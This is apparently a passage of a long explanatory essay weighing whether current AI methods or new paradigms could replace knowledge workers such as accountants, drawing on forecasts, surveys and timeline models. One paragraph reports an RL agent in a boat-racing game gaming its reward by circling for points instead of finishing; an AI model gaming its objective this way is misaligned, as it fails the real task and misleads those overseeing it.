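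Long tasks matter more in office work. In October 2026 LeCun and colleagues proposed H-JEPA, which stacks several predictors. The top level predicts far ahead, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the level below. An accountant plans a month-end close in a similar way, by working out which accounts must be finished before she can draw up the statements. A robot can see whether it has picked up a cup, but nobody has shown that a comparable system can represent a ledger, a tax rule and a client's intentions well enough to plan with them.

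LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September 2026 that the company was still researching and building, and that it had disclosed no product plans or timetable. Oliver Cameron, who runs another world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, which came out about four years before GPT-4. World models may not improve as fast as GPT-2's successors did, because suitable video is much scarcer than text was. To get more of it, some start-ups pay people to film themselves doing housework with head-mounted cameras.

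### Learning without human text

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a superintelligence that learns by trial and error, without imitating human data. Its best evidence that this could work is AlphaZero, which Silver helped create and which beat the strongest chess program. The company has no product yet, but Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026. By September it was valued at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026).

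The approach could make discoveries that no human text contains, but a large part of an accountant's knowledge consists of rules that people made up. A system wouldn't discover the filing deadline for a tax return by playing business simulations, so it would have to read the rules at some point. It would also need a simulation of clients and tax authorities realistic enough to learn from. Silver has said that other forms of AI, including language, are in good hands, so automating office work is evidently not his first goal.

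Sutton and Khurram Javed are pursuing a related idea at Oak Lab, with agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks language models capture roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also expects any simulator to be far simpler than the real world, so an agent would have to keep learning after deployment. Continual learning suits office work better than training on a fixed game does, but nobody has shown that it works there.

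Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks systems like these would be harder to make safe than language models, which pick up roughly normal human values from text. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and ignored the finish line. A company that found similar behaviour in a system that could make payments might need to do a lot of extra testing before selling it.

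### Adding rules and changing the architecture

Neurosymbolic AI combines a language model with explicit concepts and rules. Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, wants its system to keep a network of concepts that the system can change after deployment. Cao compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however finely it is woven. In the company's demonstration, an engineer asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet, and the system proposed a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. When a writer for the publication Transformer and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar, and scientists had published such designs for decades. The demonstration is therefore poor evidence that the task required more than a language model.

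Accountancy has many explicit rules, so this approach might suit it. It also keeps the language model, which would make it easier to adopt than LeCun's or Silver's approach. But the rule-based programs of the 1970s left out whatever experts couldn't put into words, and a new version would have to learn that knowledge some other way.

Jerry Tworek's plan is even closer to the current approach. While at OpenAI, he believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last step needed for general intelligence, which in 2024 he thought might arrive in 2025. He later saw test scores rise without a matching improvement in reliability outside the laboratory. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that he now thinks models lack the ability to keep learning after deployment, and that he has founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini.

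Tworek and Anil want an architecture with a built-in method of learning, so that a model can learn from a few new examples without being retrained or forgetting what it knew. They don't think they have to abandon the Transformer entirely. Anil also objects to its fixed number of layers and regards chains of thought as a workaround that uses too much compute. The founders have unusually relevant experience, but they have only described what a new architecture should do and haven't reported results from one.

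In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original Transformer paper, from Google to lead its architecture research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. The hire weakens Alexander's claim that leading companies won't pursue new paradigms while the old one works. It doesn't show that OpenAI considers Transformers inadequate, since Shazeer also helped develop mixture-of-experts models, which improved them. OpenAI also has enough computing power to test new ideas in models large enough to reveal their real value.

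### Whether existing data centres would shorten the wait

Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up and won't have to do so again. Training GPT-4 took around a million times as much computing power as training the first GPT, and companies had to buy the chips and build the data centres. He argues that if someone found a new approach in 2030, a willing company could soon supply the computing power it needed.

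Within a year of o1's release, xAI appears to have been spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which supports his view. Silver's plans also support it. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google Cloud, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to invent special hardware.

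Alexander's claim applies best to new approaches that use chips much as the old one does. It is weaker for a design that can't spread its work across many chips at once. An LSTM, for example, has to finish one token before it starts on the next, so adding chips helps it less. Anil says that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware.

Developers built up more than chips after 2017. They needed three years to publish a scaling law for Transformers and two more to correct its advice about how much text to use. Gundlach and colleagues warn that finding good settings for another architecture might take similar effort. World models would need new video, and systems that learn by trial and error would need new practice environments. A developer that trained models at four sizes, each ten times as large as the last, and spent six months on each would need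 two years, even with every chip already in place. Changing a component would take much less time if the existing settings still worked.

Money could also be an obstacle. A company might decide, as OpenAI did with Sora, that it can't afford a second line of models. It would have to move chips from products that earn money to an approach that might still do worse than the old one for a year or two.

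A long search does not have to cause an equally long delay, because the current route keeps improving in the meantime. Let $w$ be the wait for a discovery, $a$ the time needed to scale it up, and $s$ the time before current methods stop making progress on the remaining work. The standstill then lasts

$$\max(0,\; w + a - s)$$

If current methods keep improving for five years and a new approach takes two years to scale up, Alexander's median wait of nine years for a discovery would lead to a six-year standstill. There is a 25% chance of a discovery within three years, which would avoid a standstill. Alexander expects the search to intensify once scaling stalls, and imagines a few months of confusion while companies try out existing proposals. A few months would be enough if one of those proposals had already worked at moderate scale, but none has yet done so for office work.

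### Could current systems find their own successor?

AI might also speed up the search. In July 2026, an OpenAI researcher said that GPT-5.6 was better at AI research than most human interns, according to The Information. In September, OpenAI said in its post on research acceleration that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. A system that can carry out experiments is useful, but choosing a direction that others have overlooked is a different skill.

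On Anthropic's own index, which uses ratings made by its own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude removed 26% of people's work without adding any, the bottleneck calculation would allow research to go at most 1.35 times as fast. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that evaluators found the company's pace had doubled. The two figures needn't conflict, because Claude may also save time on work that people lead, and the company may have added staff and chips, but they make it hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI.

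The same article describes a research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. That is evidence against the idea that these models can only repeat known results. But someone had already stated the conjecture, and mathematicians can check a proof without building anything. A researcher looking for a successor to the Transformer has no such statement to start from, and can find out whether an idea works only through expensive training runs.

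In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work more directly by giving Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. But the failures fit the pattern in Epoch AI's tests, in which agents could run an experiment but drew a false conclusion from it.

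Searching for better components is easier to automate. Fichtl and colleagues describe a program called STAR that generates many combinations of known layer types, tests them, varies the best ones and repeats the process. It produced designs that beat carefully tuned Transformers on several measures of quality and efficiency, and one company has built a small model this way. But STAR can only combine what its designers included in the search. It also has to test most candidates at small sizes, where a design whose benefits grow with scale may get only mediocre results.

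Marblestone accepts that a scaled-up language model could discover how to make models learn continually without having that ability itself, because it would be doing a researcher's job. He doesn't expect this soon, since he thinks it will be hard for language models to move beyond the current paradigm. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) conclude that the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is not yet self-sustaining.

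Even a very good automated researcher would have to wait for large experiments. A five-year project might consist of two years of thinking and programming and three years of training and evaluating big models. If AI did the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project would still take 3.2 years. To shorten it much further, the AI would have to run fewer or smaller experiments, which means predicting from a small model what a large one will do. Human researchers have often gotten such predictions wrong, and no public test yet measures whether AI systems predict better.

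## What surveys, forecasting models and past predictions say

No experiment can settle in advance whether the current approach will stall or how long its successor would take to develop, so people often ask researchers what they expect. The most quoted figure is that 76% of AI researchers doubt that scaling will be enough.

### What the 76% were asked

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey, AAAI (2025), had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over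 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots, so the 76% is probably based on fewer than 475 answers.

The question was about scaling up "current AI approaches" without modifying them, and the phrase covered more than language models. Respondents could answer "unlikely" because they thought Transformers were a dead end or because they expected Transformers to need a method of continual learning. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of bigger pretraining runs.

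Their other answers suggest that they thought symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) were missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% believed that such techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons like a person. Most also said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. But a Transformer that writes a program and runs it on a ledger is already using a symbolic tool, so the current route in the broad sense may include part of what these respondents wanted to add.

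An AFP article carried by Fortune (2025) presented the 76% figure as support for LeCun's doubts about scaling. The figure does support those doubts, but it isn't evidence for LeCun's own alternative or for a long delay.

In a newer poll, some researchers who thought AGI needs a breakthrough did not expect a long wait for it. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. That group must overlap with the 52.4% who said AGI needs a breakthrough,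 so at least 18% of respondents held both views. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, and the fall from 76% to 52.4% doesn't show a trend because the questions and samples were different.

Leaders of AI companies also disagree. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning as gaps, according to Fortune (2026). This is consistent with his estimate of a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI's Greg Brockman instead stresses what better pretraining can still add. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, which is a much higher standard than the work of an accounts department requires.

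### When researchers expect machines to do everything

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers about AI timelines since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the group invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, taken from papers at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

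AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
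| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The 2024 survey's answer for when machines could do every occupation was 2098, 56 years after its answer for every task. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the dates should be close. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why they differ so much. Respondents may imagine tasks one at a time when asked about tasks, but whole jobs with all their odd duties when asked about occupations. Both questions include physical work and ask what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. The dates are therefore poor estimates for office work, but the shift towards earlier dates is informative. Most of it came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

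For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AGI, which is closer to full replacement of knowledge workers. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, and it answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much as human labour.

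The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of very roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

This standard is much stricter than full replacement in one occupation, because a single job that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. An AI accountant could arrive years earlier. In other ways the standard is looser, because people could still do 10% of the tasks and an AI accountant could cost $196 an hour, five times the median wage. Panelists also had to predict what the panel will think. The institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented a question of this kind, as described in the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's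 *Introducing LEAP*.

Experts disagree a good deal, which median forecasts don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked whether AI will solve one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a probability of about 81% or more and another quarter gave about 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

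The panel's median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of that forecast with more than seven months to go. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. Reaching eight hours from Mythos's score would take about 1.4 doublings, or six months at the pace the UK AI Security Institute measured. The experts evidently expected either progress to slow sharply or models to have trouble with longer tasks.

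### Models that turn trends into dates

Forecasting models are based on explicit assumptions rather than an overall impression. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which estimates how much computing power a model would need to imitate human work convincingly.

It starts from the scaling law, where $L$ is a model's loss and $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor. Suppose a judge who knows the statistics of human writing perfectly has to decide whether a text came from a person or the model. On average, each token gives the judge $L-E$ units of evidence. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about

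$$k = \frac{\ln 100}{L-E}$$

tokens. For Chinchilla, $L-E$ is 0.157, so 29 tokens are enough. If a model's text has to pass as human for 10,000 tokens, the length of a long report, $L-E$ must fall to 0.00046. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that takes about 14 powers of ten more computing power than Chinchilla used, which is hopeless.

Human judges are much worse at this than the ideal one. If a person needed 50 times as many tokens (an invented figure), $L-E$ would only have to fall to 0.023. The model would then need about $3 \times 10^{28}$ operations, slightly less than the run that would use up the stock of text. The assumption about the judge therefore changes the number of operations needed by more than nine powers of ten. The uncertainty in $E$ is also larger than 0.023.

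Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper limit, because a system may do a job well without writing exactly as a person would. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and a 70% chance that it arrives by 2050. These inputs extrapolate past trends and are not Epoch's considered view.

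The direct approach assumes that imitating text well enough is the same as doing the work. But if a client's reason for an odd freight entry appears nowhere in the context, even an ideal predictor has to guess it, and that uncertainty is part of $E$. A model could therefore write a memo that nobody can tell from an accountant's and still give the wrong reason. The direct approach can estimate when current methods would produce convincing text, but it takes for granted most of what is disputed about learning on the job.

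The AI Futures model starts from METR's time horizons instead. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version uses time horizons to set how much effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, such a system needs.

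The horizon an Automated Coder needs is a matter of judgment. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 28 months if each takes four months and 49 months if each takes seven. A horizon of ten working years would take over three more doublings. The August 2026 update moved the forecast slightly earlier. The forecast date for an Automated Coder does not apply to an automated accountant, because programs can check code much more easily than most office work.

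AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scores models on ten equally weighted capabilities, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. A straight line through these two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But a model with perfect scores on nine capabilities and zero on the tenth would still score 90%. The essay names continual learning as one of the largest remaining challenges, and the average could keep rising for years while that ability, the one an accounts department needs most, barely improves.

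Ege Erdil, who worked with Besiroglu on the corrected Chinchilla formula, argued in 2025 that full automation of remote work was probably about two decades away. In his view, AI has gained major new abilities along with enormous increases in computing power, but it still lacks several abilities that work requires, and computing power can't keep growing at the recent rate for long. By the earlier estimates, training compute grew about a millionfold from the first GPT to GPT-4, but a run only a thousand times larger than GPT-4's would use up the available text.

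Later results count against part of Erdil's case. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 41% in just over a year, much faster than a forecast of two decades would suggest. The remaining abilities may be the hardest, so this doesn't refute him. His argument also depends on how one counts abilities. If long-term memory, planning and judgment all improve with the same training, there may be far fewer separate abilities than he thinks.

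### Predictions that can be checked

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon: within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a person can | Wrong by 1985, and still unfulfilled |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: within five years, deep learning will do better than radiologists | Hospitals still depend on radiologists |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun: text alone will never teach a model that an object on a table moves with the table | Chatbots could answer this within about a year |
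| March 2022 | Gary Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Models have improved greatly since |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei: AGI could arrive as early as 2026 | Disputed |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Anthropic reported this for its own code by November 2026 |

These are well-known predictions by prominent people, chosen to include mistakes by both optimists and sceptics. They aren't a random sample, and people tend to remember famous mistakes, so the reasons they failed are more useful than a count of which group was wrong more often.

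LeCun argued that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn what happens to an object on a moving table, because nobody bothers to write down something so obvious. He underestimated how much a model can infer from text that never states a fact directly. Once the example became famous, models could have learned the answer from discussions of his claim, but they also handle variations of the example. Still, LeCun's main interest is closer to controlling a robot that has to push a table, which is harder than answering a question about one.

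Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was less specific. He argued that scaling might not fix unreliable reasoning and that neural networks should be combined with symbolic methods. Deep learning as a whole clearly had not hit a wall, but part of his diagnosis held up, since much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and tools, and models still make confident mistakes.

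Amodei's prediction about code was wrong mainly about timing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026, more than a year after the end of the three-to-six-month window he gave. Amodei had not limited his prediction to Anthropic, which was one of the most likely places for it to come true. Anthropic still employs engineers, who decide what to build and check the results.

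His remark that AGI "could" arrive as early as 2026 is hard to score. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for AGI, by its own definition, is 2050. Simon and Hinton made clearer mistakes. Hinton was talking about an earlier kind of neural network, and Simon about symbolic programs, so neither prediction is evidence about the limits of Transformers. Hinton's prediction does show how easily a forecaster can mistake one task, reading scans, for all of a radiologist's job.

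### Combining the two possibilities

An illustrative calculation with invented inputs can combine the arguments about ceilings and waiting times. Let $p$ be the chance that the current route is enough, and suppose it would then take five years. Otherwise, AI needs a new technique, which developers take three years to scale up once it arrives. The chance of waiting more than $t$ years for that technique is $9/(9+t)$, using Scott Alexander's formula and the nine years since the Transformer.

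To succeed within ten years, a new technique has to arrive within seven. The chance of that is $7/16$, so the total is

$$P(\text{within 10 years}) = p + (1-p)\times\frac{7}{16}$$

| Chance that the current route is enough | Success within ten years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 80% | 89% |

Success here means that full replacement becomes technically possible, whether or not firms have carried it out. Hassabis's estimate of roughly 50% corresponds to the middle row, although he was talking about AGI. Even for someone who thinks the current route will probably fail, the chance of success within ten years is above 50%, because the formula allows for an early discovery.

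The next table starts from the middle row and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Success within ten years |
|---|---|
| No change | 72% |
| Current route takes 12 years instead of 5 | 22% |
| Missing discovery is like long reasoning (2 years old) | 89% |
| Missing discovery is like multi-layer networks (59 years old) | 55% |
| Scaling up the new technique takes 1 year | 75% |
| Scaling up the new technique takes 6 years | 65% |

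The speed of the current route matters most. If that route is enough but takes 12 years, it contributes nothing within ten. The 22% is too low because a new technique could overtake a slow one. Allowing for this raises the figure to 44%, but the change is still the largest in the table. The size of the missing discovery matters second most, about as much as changing $p$ from 20% to 80%. The time needed to scale up a new technique matters least. People who argue only about whether the Transformer has a ceiling may be neglecting the more important question of whether progress will slow down before reaching it.

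All these figures may be too optimistic. Even if $p$ is zero, meaning the current route certainly fails, the illustration gives a 53% chance of success by 2039, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast implies only about 20%. The institute's stricter definition explains some of the difference, but its experts probably also expect either a much longer search for new techniques or much slower progress from a working technique to AI that can replace a professional.
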